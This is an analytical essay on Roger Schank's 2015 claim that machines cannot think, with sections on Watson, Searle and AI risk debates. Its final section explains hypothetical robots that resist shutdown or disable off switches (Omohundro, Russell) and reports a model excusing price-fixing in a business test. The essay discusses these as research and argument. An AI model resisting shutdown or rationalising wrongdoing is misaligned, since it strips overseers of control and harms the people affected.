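# Roger Schank's 2015 essay "Machines That Think Are in the Movies" and his criticism of AI hype

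## Who Schank was and what the essay says

*Machines That Think Are in the Movies* is a short essay by Roger Schank (1946–2023), an American computer scientist and psychologist who had worked since the late 1960s on getting computers to understand stories. It appeared in January 2015 on Edge, the literary agent John Brockman's website, as one of 186 answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Schank answered that machines cannot think and will not any time soon, and that nobody needs to fear them. He also complained that inflated promises had caused artificial intelligence (AI) to lose funding for the kind of research he valued.

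### From story programs to teaching software

Schank taught at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and at Yale from 1974 to 1989, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*. He first worked on language, and treated meaning as central to its study rather than syntax, as Noam Chomsky, the leading linguist of the day, did. Schank later called Chomsky "my serious enemy". He thought a program that understood a sentence should turn it into a representation of its ideas, whatever language the sentence was in. To do this, he reduced English verbs to a small set of basic acts, eleven according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Hall of Fame*.

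Stories were harder than single sentences because they leave most things out, and a reader has to supply them. Working with the psychologist Robert Abelson at Yale, Schank proposed that people do this with scripts, stored sequences of expected events for familiar situations. The restaurant script has roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier), props (tables, a menu, food, a bill) and entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money). Bower et al. (1979) give a three-line story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story leaves out the meal itself, but a reader who knows the script infers that John was hungry and sat down at a table, that a cook made the lasagna and a waiter brought it, and that John ate it and his payment was for it. The script also explains why the next sentence could mention "the waiter" without introducing one.

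Schank's group built these inferences into a program, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which could answer questions about such stories. Lehnert described the method in *What Makes SAM Run?* SAM could follow a story only if someone had written the script for it into the program. In their 1977 chapter *Plans*, Schank and Abelson admitted that nobody could write a script for every possible story. People must also have a more general way of working out what others are trying to do.

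Schank became more and more interested in what happens when a script fails. If the waiter never brings the food, the customer has to work out why. According to Schank, this is when people learn. He tells the story behind the resulting theory of memory in *Information Is Surprises* (1996), the online version of a chapter from one of Brockman's books. Schank had complained to a friend that his wife always overcooked his steak. This reminded the friend of a time in England, thirty years earlier, when he could not get his hair cut as short as he wanted. Steak and haircuts have nothing in common on the surface, but in both cases someone had agreed to perform a service and did not do it as asked.

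Schank concluded that people label their experiences by the goals, problems and lessons in them, and that a matching label brings the old experience to mind. He called this indexing. The old case then helps with the new one. Schank asked his wife, and she had indeed overcooked the steak because she thought he wanted it too rare. The general method is case-based reasoning, where a person or program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar past case and adapting it.

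In 1989 Schank moved to Northwestern University to set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences, with a ten-year, $30 million grant from Andersen Consulting. At its height the institute had 200 people, and much of their work was on teaching software. One program taught biology by letting children design their own animal. The National Science Foundation objected that it did not fit the curriculum, since sixth-graders do not take biology. By 2015 Schank was chief executive of Socratic Arts, one of several learning-technology companies he had founded.

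### The occasion

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on those dangers, recalled a year later that such questions "were simply not a part of mainstream discussions" when the book came out. That soon changed. The entrepreneur Elon Musk caused a controversy in late October, according to CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'*. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat". The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the BBC the warning in that headline in early December, when asked about his new speech software. Ingham and Mollard (2014) began their news report on the affair with the killer machines of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I,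 Robot* and *The Terminator*. IBM, meanwhile, was promoting Watson, the question-answering system that had beaten two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman cited Bostrom and Hawking when he put the title question to his contributors. He also asked whether AIs would expect civil rights and what kind of society they would want for themselves, and he added, "Enough already with the science fiction and the movies." Some of Schank's phrases look odd without this prompt, because he is answering Brockman nearly word for word when he dismisses civil rights for machines or denies that AI will lead to "machines that create a new society".

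The contributors wrote without seeing one another's answers, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro mentions in *Edge Essay* (2015). Bostrom was therefore not replying to Schank when he asked, in his own Edge answer, for more research on how to control a superintelligence, and contributors who agreed with Schank were not endorsing his essay. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, wrote in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015) that the hype had run far ahead of reality. He also saw no reason in principle why silicon could not think, a point on which Schank does not commit himself.

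### The argument of the essay

Schank begins: "Machines cannot think. They are not going to think any time soon." He calls it "just plain silly" to worry about them, regulate them or grant them civil rights. He then turns to the 1980s and expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human experts. He writes that overselling these systems killed serious funding for AI that tries to build "virtual humans". Few people still work on that, he says, but the media tell everyone to be afraid.

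Schank describes two ways to do AI. One is to copy humans by modelling how they think, remember and use language. The other is to out-compute them with fast search and statistics. In his example, chess, early programs tried to out-compute their opponents, and when that failed, researchers began studying and imitating expert players. By 2015 out-computing was popular again. Schank doesn't object to people calling both methods AI, but he expects neither to produce machines with a society of their own.

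Schank is not afraid of machines out-computing people, because a computer can count quickly without understanding what it is counting. He cites Watson as evidence, in particular its wrong answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue about a gymnast with a missing leg. He thinks such machines lack intelligence, because an intelligent machine would know the causes of events and how people feel about them, and could foresee what an action may lead to. This is what Schank means by understanding, and the restaurant script was supposed to give a machine something close to it on a small scale.

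Schank includes himself among the researchers who try to copy humans, and he says they can model only the parts of the mind that they understand. They understand a little about language and learning and much less about consciousness or memory retrieval. His current project is a program that holds thousands of video stories from experts and offers the right one at the right moment. Schank is happy to call it AI, but he answers "Not exactly" to the question of whether it thinks, because people have to index every story and the computer only matches the labels.

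The last part of the essay is about fear of AI. Schank writes that if engineers could build a mobile, intelligent machine, people would first use it as a household servant, certainly not to take over the world. He says nobody can build that servant yet, because it would have to understand complaints about its cooking and learn from its mistakes. He also sees no reason for anyone to give it the human needs that make real servants form unions. He ends by telling everyone to stop worrying and root for "some nice AI stuff that we can all enjoy".

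Schank's essay mixes three claims, about thinking, fear and hype, and each could be right or wrong without the others. His claim about thinking is that existing systems match words or labels without understanding them, and to his credit he holds his own program to the same standard as IBM's.

Schank gives two separate reasons for his claim about fear. The first is that machines that out-compute people do not know what they are doing. This makes them harmless only if a machine must understand what it is doing to cause damage, which Schank does not argue. The second is that people build machines for particular jobs and would not give them human needs, which would apply even to a machine that did think. His claim about hype is mostly historical. He says exaggerated promises drove away funding for one kind of research, which could be true whatever machines turn out to be capable of.

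### How the forecast moved

In the 1970s and 1980s, Schank used to tell reporters that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. He admitted this in *AI?* (2008), his reply when Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. He wrote that the prediction had seemed "a safe answer since no one could ever tell me I was wrong".

Schank had expressed doubts before the confession, saying by the mid-1990s that very intelligent machines might not arrive in his lifetime. He made fun of the "magic-bullet theory", the hope that somebody in a garage would invent the one thing that makes a computer intelligent. He thought a machine would have to build up its knowledge slowly, by reading the newspaper every day, asking questions and having conversations.

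In 2008 he withdrew the old forecast altogether because he had come to think that people do not know how they do what they do. They speak, understand and follow gut feelings, then invent the reasons afterwards, so a researcher cannot learn how to copy them just by asking. In his view, a machine with real intelligence would need to have intuitions, develop a personality from its own goals, and even dream.

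He proposed building "specialized intelligences" instead. One would contain every shipping accident that had ever happened, and its cause. Another would contain every interesting sales story, and a third would help presidents by containing every decision the government had made, indexed well enough to apply to the case at hand. This is case-based reasoning on a large scale. Schank wrote that AI "in the traditional sense" would not come in his lifetime or his grandson's, but that some new kind of machine intelligence might one day be smarter than people.

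Schank's harshest criticism came in *Artificial Intelligence* (2014), his answer to the Edge question of which scientific idea was ready for retirement. He nominated his own field. "I declare Artificial Intelligence dead," he wrote, and suggested renaming it "the attempt to get computers to do really cool stuff". He wrote that the humanlike robot of the films "will never appear in reality". In his view, nobody had ever tried to build one, so AI had not failed at it. He had just judged the Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs try to pass for people in conversation, and it had taken him maybe thirty seconds to tell the programs from the people. He also thought it was impossible for a computer to start out knowing nothing and improve by interacting with people.

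One year later, Schank softens most of these claims, replacing "never" with "any time soon". He calls the household robot "way beyond anything we can do", which is a remark about the present, and goes on to describe what building one would require. He also calls his story program AI, although he had only just pronounced AI dead. The exception to this softening is the essay's first sentence, "Machines cannot think", which has no time limit. If he meant it as a claim about all possible machines, the essay offers very little support for it. He denies that his own program thinks because people still do the indexing, which might not be true of a better program. The rest of the essay suggests he meant the sentence as a forecast, which can be checked.

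### Reception

Direct replies to the essay are hard to find. Judging by the press items Edge collected, the newspapers that printed selections from the answers in January 2015, including *El Mundo*, *La Nación* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, chose other contributors. Schank kept repeating the argument. In Daniel Faggella's September 2015 article *The Call for a Storytelling Computer*, Schank called it "a horrific mistake" to have defined AI through chess.

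Brockman's book of the answers, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, followed in October 2015, and its reviewers passed over Schank too. An advance notice, which Edge reprinted under the book's title (2015), said every contributor knew that humans can already make a thinking machine in less than a year, apparently meaning a baby. It also called a thinking computer possible "and, therefore, inevitable". That is hard to reconcile with Schank's essay, which begins "Machines cannot think." The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015), a long and admiring review by another contributor, quoted about a dozen of the essays. For a plain denial, it used the physicist Freeman Dyson's three-sentence answer.

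The most critical review came from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström (2015) complained that many writers dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI, but that hardly any of them offer arguments above the level of "slogans and one-liners". His example was the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Häggström had read only a minority of the pieces and does not mention Schank, but part of his complaint applies to Schank too. Schank's phrase "just plain silly" is a slogan, though his point about servants and needs is a brief argument.

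Schank got some notice from people who worry about AI. For MIRI, Bensinger (2015) compiled *What to think about machines that think*, a set of excerpts from the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. He chose passages about what AI systems would want and what would result. From Schank's essay he included the passages on the household robot and the union of robot servants, but not those on Watson and the story program. He added no comment, but pointed readers to his earlier replies to two other sceptics, Rodney Brooks and Steven Pinker.

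Later scholars have mostly not discussed the essay. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, drew on nearly forty pieces from Brockman's book to argue that computers will never match human intelligence. They make Schank's point that Watson did not understand what its correct answers meant, but they do not list him in their references. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) does list him, but for a separate blog post with the blunter thesis that Hawking was afraid of AI "without having a clue what AI is".

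## Whether machines that match words or patterns can think

Schank argues that machines that out-compute people do not think, because thinking requires understanding and these machines count and match symbols without understanding them. The argument is valid, and most people would accept that thinking involves some understanding, so its success depends almost entirely on the claim that the machines lack understanding. Schank supports that claim mainly with one wrong answer on a quiz show.

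His other example, chess, does not help his case because it leaves out the later success of computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by fast search. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) had already noted that toy stores sold chess programs, but he did not count them as AI because brute-force search explained neither how people play nor how to solve other problems. That is a reason to doubt that Deep Blue thought, but it is a poor guide to what such a machine can do.

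### The gymnast's missing leg

The *Jeopardy!* clue, in the category Olympic Oddities, was about "the anatomical oddity of U.S. gymnast George Eyser", who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904. According to The Jeopardy! Fan, Eyser had lost a leg under a train and wore a wooden one. The champion Ken Jennings buzzed in first and guessed that Eyser was missing a hand (Lieberman, 2011, *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*), though Schank remembers the guess as an arm. Watson then answered "What is a leg?", and the host rejected it because the right response was that the leg was missing.

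*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how IBM's Watson worked. It first parsed the clue and looked for a word giving the type of answer. Then it searched its stored texts and pulled out several hundred candidate answers, such as titles, names and short snippets. A quick check cut these to about a hundred. For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the passages it found. Finally, a model trained on old questions combined the scores, ranked the candidates and estimated the chance that the top one was right, and Watson buzzed if that chance was high enough.

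The paper came out before the match, so applying its account of the method to Eyser is an inference. The clue's word for the answer type was presumably "oddity". Passages about Eyser would mention his leg, so "leg" would score well on any measure of closeness to the words of the clue. The check on answer type should have ruled it out, since a leg is a body part but not an oddity. Ferrucci and colleagues call this check "a common source of critical errors". They found 2,500 different answer types in a sample of 20,000 clues, far too many to prepare for one by one.

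David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, gave much the same explanation as Schank. "The computer wouldn't know that a missing leg is odder than anything else," he said in eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* (2011). Lieberman adds that people write some sentences because they are true and others because they are surprising, and Watson could not tell which was which.

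Watson also did not receive the other players' answers. A person who had just heard "missing a hand" could say "a leg" and mean a missing leg, but Watson's "a leg" could not have referred to the earlier answer. IBM's programmers had not expected this to matter, according to Gizmodo Australia.

A program built on Schank's principles would start from expectations. Gymnasts have two arms and two legs, and they need both legs to land. When the program reads that Eyser had a wooden leg, an expectation fails, and that failure is the oddity. The word "missing" then comes with the answer, because it describes what went wrong. Jennings seems to have reasoned this way. He apparently did not know the fact about Eyser, yet his answer had the right form. But somebody would have to give the program its expectations about gymnasts, and about everything else that might come up on *Jeopardy!*

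Schank gets one important detail wrong when he writes that "Watson depends on Google." The rules kept Watson off the web during play. It searched its own store of 200 million pages, including all of Wikipedia, according to the encyclopedia entry *Watson (computer)*. IBM had collected some of that material from the web beforehand.

Watson also did more than search for keywords. Ferrucci and colleagues describe a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon in September 1974. One stored passage says that Ford pardoned Nixon. Counting shared words cannot separate the two men, but one of Watson's scorers compared the grammar of the clue with that of the passage and favoured Nixon, the person pardoned. In tests, Watson attempted about 70% of clues and got about 85% of those right. IBM's previous system had answered every clue in a sample of 500 and got 13% right.

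None of this is understanding in Schank's sense. Knowing that Ford pardoned Nixon is different from knowing why he did it or how voters reacted. So Schank was probably right about Watson, but one bad answer is weak evidence for his view, and Watson's method was less crude than he claimed.

### Who puts the knowledge in

Schank's own story-telling program also relied on people to interpret its stories. His team labelled each expert's story by the points it made, the ideas it refuted, the expert's goals and the problems that got in the way. The program compared those labels with a user's question, or with an analysis of what the user was trying to do, and played the closest story. Schank writes of the labelling, "Only people can do this." In his September 2015 interview with Faggella, he added that a storytelling computer would not know who the user was, adapt to them or get smarter.

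For decades, progress had been limited by the need for people to write knowledge into programs by hand. Schank recounts that in 1978 his students followed SAM with FRUMP, a faster program that looked only for the gist of a story. It covered roughly fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75% of the stories within them. A branch of the Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank had to hire people to write in more knowledge. After a year, FRUMP was only slightly more reliable.

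His company then built ATRANS, which read messages about money transfers between banks. The messages were all similar in content, but building ATRANS still took "something like thirty man-years", on top of the earlier work on SAM and FRUMP. Much of that time went into details such as the abbreviations of bank names. ATRANS worked, and several international banks used it, but it covered one very narrow subject.

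Schank concluded that AI is "in the size". He thought a program that handles five examples is probably less than a tenth the size of one that handles fifty. A grandfather with three stories has no trouble choosing one to tell, but if he has thousands, the hard part is finding the right one quickly, and Schank believed intelligence lay in that ability.

In the same paper he rejected what he called the magic-bullet view, on which nobody has to represent knowledge explicitly. If the machine connects things efficiently, intelligence emerges "as a byproduct of unanticipated connections". This describes today's language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, fairly well. They picked up a great deal of knowledge about things like restaurants and gymnasts from text, without developers writing scripts or expectations for them.

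Schank was right that size mattered but wrong about how a machine would have to reach it. In 2011, according to eWeek, IBM's blog suggested that Watson could come to understand what an oddity is "by reading more material and playing more games". That was optimistic for Watson, but it was a better guess about where the knowledge would come from than the idea of hiring people to write it in.

The same change weakens the claim that only people can index stories. Anyone can now ask a language model to read a transcript and label the goals, problems and lessons in it. A fairly easy experiment could test whether those labels would retrieve the right story as often as labels by Schank's team.

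### The same charge against Schank

Long before Schank accused Watson of not knowing what it was saying, the philosopher John Searle made the same criticism of Schank's own programs. Searle (1980) used them as his main example in *Minds, brains, and programs*. In one story Searle gives, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether the man ate the hamburger, they say no. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, but Searle denied that the programs understood the story.

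Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. Without telling him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so its understanding is "zero".

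The obvious reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was not persuaded. His *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the process in his head to Dr. Jekyll, who might know Chinese even though Hyde does not. McCarthy has the stronger argument. Searle infers that the system cannot understand because it is part of a man who does not, but parts often have properties that the whole lacks. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't show whether the system understands.

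Searle says that his argument applies to any computer simulation of the mind and does not depend on the details of Schank's programs, which is awkward for Schank. If Searle is right, a machine that copies humans is no closer to understanding than one that out-computes them, and Schank's essay depends on that contrast. If Searle is wrong, Schank needs another reason to say that a machine that answers correctly does not understand.

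Schank published a commentary, *Understanding Searle*, in the same issue. In a later blog post, *Is IBM trying to kill off AI research by misusing the word "cognitive?"* (Schank, 2016), he wrote that Searle had visited his lab for a week, talked more to the students than to him, and left with the wrong idea. Schank denied ever believing in strong AI, which he took to be the view that a computer able to do smart things is thinking.

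Earlier evidence supports Schank's account, though people tend to remember old disputes in their own favor. In *The Current State Of AI* (1983), he was already complaining about his own group's programs. He wrote that a story understander "loses all credibility as an intelligent system" if it reads one story three times and does not get bored or even notice. He also wrote that a program that does not learn from its own actions is not AI, and he admitted that this ruled out most of the field.

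Joseph Weizenbaum made a more specific criticism of Schank's methods. He had written ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a therapist by picking out key words, and had been upset when people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Schank quotes in another post of May 2016, Weizenbaum considered the sentence "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" He granted that Schank's methods might represent its literal meaning, but could not see how they would ever detect in it a shy young man's "desperate longing for love".

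Weizenbaum was pointing to something the programs could not do, and unlike Searle, he said outright that this did not prove it impossible. Schank said he had always liked the dinner question, and he thought any computer tutor should pass a version of it by working out what a student feels and needs.

### What a "fleshist" would accept

In the post about IBM, Schank also says he used to tell his classes that he was a "fleshist", meaning he would assume that a person who said something was thinking, but would not assume this of a machine that said the same thing.

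Schank's denial that a machine can think depends on what the machine is made of, so no performance could refute it, even if the machine passed every test he ever proposed. He gives no argument for this position. Marcus wrote that "carbon isn't magical", and even Searle allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

Schank did not hold consistently to his fleshist remark. Earlier that month he had asked whether a computer could have creative thoughts, and answered, "Of course it could in principle". His Edge essay ties intelligence to abilities that a machine can turn out to have, such as predicting what actions will lead to. The fleshist remark is best treated as an expression of his temperament, and his claims about abilities are more interesting because they could be shown to be wrong.

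The newsletter essay *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* defends a standard between the two, under which a system understands if it processes information in ways that do the same job as the processes behind understanding in the brain. It argues that language models have key elements of this but not all of them. A good answer would then be evidence of understanding but not proof, and researchers would also have to look inside the model. The standard is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly which processes in the brain matter, as Schank repeatedly pointed out.

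### Ten questions

Schank once proposed a test made up of ten questions that he thought anybody would find easy and that "no computer can answer well". He hoped that computers would manage it one day. The questions appear in FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*, from the September 2017 issue of *Banking Technology*.

In one of Schank's examples, you invite a friend to dinner, and he replies that he already has a pizza on the way. Schank asks what the friend will eat, whether he will need cutlery and why he will stick to his plans. The story mentions neither eating nor cutlery. As with the restaurant script, answering these questions requires knowing that people order food to eat it, don't like to waste it and mostly eat pizza with their hands. It also helps to notice that the friend is turning down the invitation.

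Machines were bad at this kind of inference when Schank wrote. Scientific American (2017) reported on a 2016 contest using Winograd schemas, sentences in which only everyday knowledge reveals what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The best of four systems answered 58% of 60 questions correctly, well below the 90% researchers wanted. By 2019, language models had passed 90% on the standard set of such problems, and a question like the one about pizza is no longer very hard for them.

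In another question, someone says they are thinking of driving from Florida to New York next week and asks, "What do you think?" Schank says a good answer depends on who is asking. The car may be too old for the trip, or so new that the owner wants to break it in, or the person may really want somewhere to stay on the way. In *10 Questions That Reveal AI's Limits*, an approving article published by Insurance Thought Leadership, the business writer Chunka Mui predicted that most AI tools would respond with routes, travel times and restaurants, and miss what the person wanted to know.

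But Schank concedes that the question is also hard for anyone who does not know the person asking, which contradicts his claim that any person could easily answer it. Strangers would also struggle to say what advice he gave a friend's son who wanted to leave school and repair cars, though readers of his books on education could guess. These questions test knowledge of the person asking as much as intelligence, so a fair test would give the machine the information a friend would have.

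Several of the other questions are about wanting things, such as what you would ask Bob Dylan if you met him. Schank complains that Watson, which met Dylan in an IBM advertisement, was not curious about him. A language model can easily produce a good question for Dylan, but it is much harder to establish whether the model wants to know the answer. Requiring that it does brings the test back towards the fleshist's position.

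Schank's description of chatbots has aged worse than his questions. In 2016 he called them "ELIZA on steroids" and said that they matched key words to canned responses, whereas people create sentences they have probably never uttered before. But language models also compose new sentences. Earlier, in 1991, Schank had written that people "rarely say anything that is very new" and mostly retell their favourite stories. The two remarks are compatible, because people tell old stories in new words. If so, new wording is not a good test of thought.

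Success in mathematics is harder to explain if these systems only search text. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not have looked up the proofs.

A model that does well on well-defined problems may still show poor judgement in open-ended work. It may stick with its first attempt at a research task or miss the findings that matter. Models that grade written work also tend to favour their own writing.

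Schank would have recognized some of this, since picking out what matters in a body of material is close to what he called indexing, and he thought learning meant revising a failed first attempt. He died in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. His 1983 requirement that a program should change as a result of its own experience is still hard for language models to meet. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, and give it a memory by storing notes that it can reread later. Such a system could identify a story it had read before if its notes recorded the earlier reading.

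## Whether there is anything to fear from such machines

Schank writes that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of." He gives four reasons: machines that out-compute people do not know what they are doing, computers have no human needs, nobody would want a servant that could organize with others, and an intelligent robot's first job would be housework.

Each reason supports a narrower conclusion than the one Schank draws. A machine that does not know what it is doing cannot hate people or want to rule them, but it can still hurt them. A machine without needs will not rebel for better treatment, though it may interfere with people for other reasons. If nobody wants robots that organize, nobody will build them on purpose, but robots might turn out to have the ability anyway.

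The point about housework is the weakest, since the first use of a technology does not limit later ones. It was also doubtful as a forecast. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, his answer to the same Edge question, Omohundro (2015) listed autonomous missiles, military drones and robot submarines among the machines introduced the year before. None of them was intelligent in Schank's sense, but armies were willing to pay for robots before households were.

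### Intelligence, autonomy and competence

Oren Etzioni, an ally of Schank's who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued the case more carefully. He answered Hawking and Musk in a December 2014 article, which The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) largely reprinted. Etzioni thought the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He pointed out that a calculator does not start making its own calculations, and that Watson was not eager to try *Wheel of Fortune* after winning *Jeopardy!* He granted that some autonomous programs, such as viruses and cyber-weapons, are scary, but said they are not intelligent. In a later lecture, he said much the same of AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, calling it a savant that did not know it had won.

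Etzioni was right that intelligence does not entail autonomy, but people can add autonomy and have good commercial reasons to do so. A company that wants a program to repair software overnight gives it a goal, some tools and permission to act without asking. Etzioni described programs that were autonomous but stupid and others that were clever but passive. His argument does not rule out building a program that is both clever and autonomous.

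Etzioni did not expect the combination soon. He wrote that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating humanity. Asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in 100 million years, so his comparison, taken literally, puts the chance below one in four million. As evidence that the field was at an early stage, the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his remark that programs could not pass fourth-grade science tests. In 2019 a program from his institute scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade test. Etzioni had not always thought the subject premature. In 1994 he co-wrote a paper on the long-term safety of AI that became widely read.

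The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a different argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He thought people who feared runaway AI were greatly overestimating machines' competence from their performance on particular tasks, like someone who sees better car engines and expects warp drives. In people, a good performance is usually a sign of wider competence. Someone who can label a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy" also knows where the baby is and how to pick it up. The image-labelling programs of the day lacked this knowledge, and might have given the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. Similarly, a chess program could beat anyone alive but could not explain to a student why a move was good.

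This is a good warning against reading too much into a demonstration, and Schank's complaint about Watson is an instance of it, but it is less good as reassurance. Brooks also wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be, or how long it would take, to give such programs a grasp of spatial structure. He recalled that many researchers had wrongly seen no future in the method behind deep learning. If progress is that hard to predict, a confident forecast of safety is also hard to defend. A machine can also do damage with performance alone, since a program that is good at breaking into computers needs no competence at anything else.

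### Harm without understanding

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who largely shares Schank's view of the danger, said that a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a person and can still kill one, meaning that people could defeat a superintelligent machine with something simple. But his example also counts against Schank, because a virus can kill without understanding what it does. The writer Nicholas Carr also found it reassuring that machines do not think as people do, but he noted in his Edge answer, posted on his blog Rough Type, that much of AI's power "stems from its very mindlessness". A computer does not tire, get distracted or have doubts. This helps in a calculation, but a person's doubts sometimes stop a bad order from being carried out.

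Three decades earlier, Schank had heard a better account of what people fear, at a 1984 panel on the future of AI transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop described meeting members of the public at a seminar. They worried that computers would invade their privacy, take their jobs and make them cogs in a rigid machine. Computers could do all of this without thinking or wanting anything. Waldrop told the researchers there was no point in dismissing such fears as neurotic or misled, and advised them "to get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He said physicists were expected to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so AI researchers should think about the effects of their own work.

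Schank, who spoke next, said he did not think it mattered what the general public believed. He takes the same attitude in his 2015 essay, where he blames the public's fear on the movies. The films explain why people imagine robot armies, but they are no reason to dismiss a clerk's worry about losing a job, which the essay does not address.

### The robot that fetches the coffee

The most serious objection to Schank concerns motives. Steve Omohundro had argued since 2007 that a machine can have motives without having human needs, because some steps, called instrumental goals, are useful for almost any goal. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it can't play while unplugged. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro argued that such a robot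 might kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in the goal of playing chess counts against murder.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". But in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that people should still build autonomous systems, and that he had seen no evidence that giving them suitable goals was extremely hard. He also complained that listeners accused him of "anthropomorphizing", though the argument relies on the chess robot having no human feelings.

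The computer scientist Stuart Russell replaced the chess robot with one that fetches coffee, and summed up the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the switch without lowering its score, its expected score is 1. A robot that acts to maximize its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a fear of death.

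Russell defended the example against LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador in a 2019 exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for touching the switch would be enough, since 0.95 is less than 0.99. But the penalty covers only the switch. If the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep people out, the designer needs another penalty, and a capable robot may find a route the designer never considered.

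Zador objected that killing people might solve the robot's problem but was hardly a natural solution. People would fight back, and a robot powerful enough not to care could just put a force field around its switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is among the things he wants to avoid. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped choosing content to maximize clicks, Russell took this as proof that clever companies do give powerful systems the wrong goal, though Facebook could at least correct the mistake afterwards.

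The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suspected that the two sides differed mainly about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not. That seems right, and it makes Schank's position look more extreme than LeCun's, because LeCun thought designers would build in safeguards, while Schank thought none were needed.

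Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), he and his colleagues worked out when such a robot would let people switch it off. Suppose the coffee robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee, which would be worth 10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that coffee now would ruin the owner's sleep, a loss of 10. Going ahead is worth 6 minus 4, or 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Offering the coffee and letting the owner decide is worth 6, provided the owner knows what is best, because the owner will refuse coffee that would ruin their sleep. The robot therefore does better by letting the owner control the switch, since it learns from the owner's decision.

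The gain shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly 40% of the time, offering the choice is worth only 2, the same as going ahead, and if the owner errs more often, the robot does better to ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A robot that is certain what people want has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. The remedy therefore depends on the robot staying uncertain and on people being reasonably good judges, and neither is guaranteed.

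Philosophers have since questioned how much the argument about instrumental goals shows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it until humanity has lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A machine with several values might likewise hold back from pursuing power.

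To show that language models have such values, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Thorstad's main point still holds, since fixing prices is far less extreme than overthrowing humanity.

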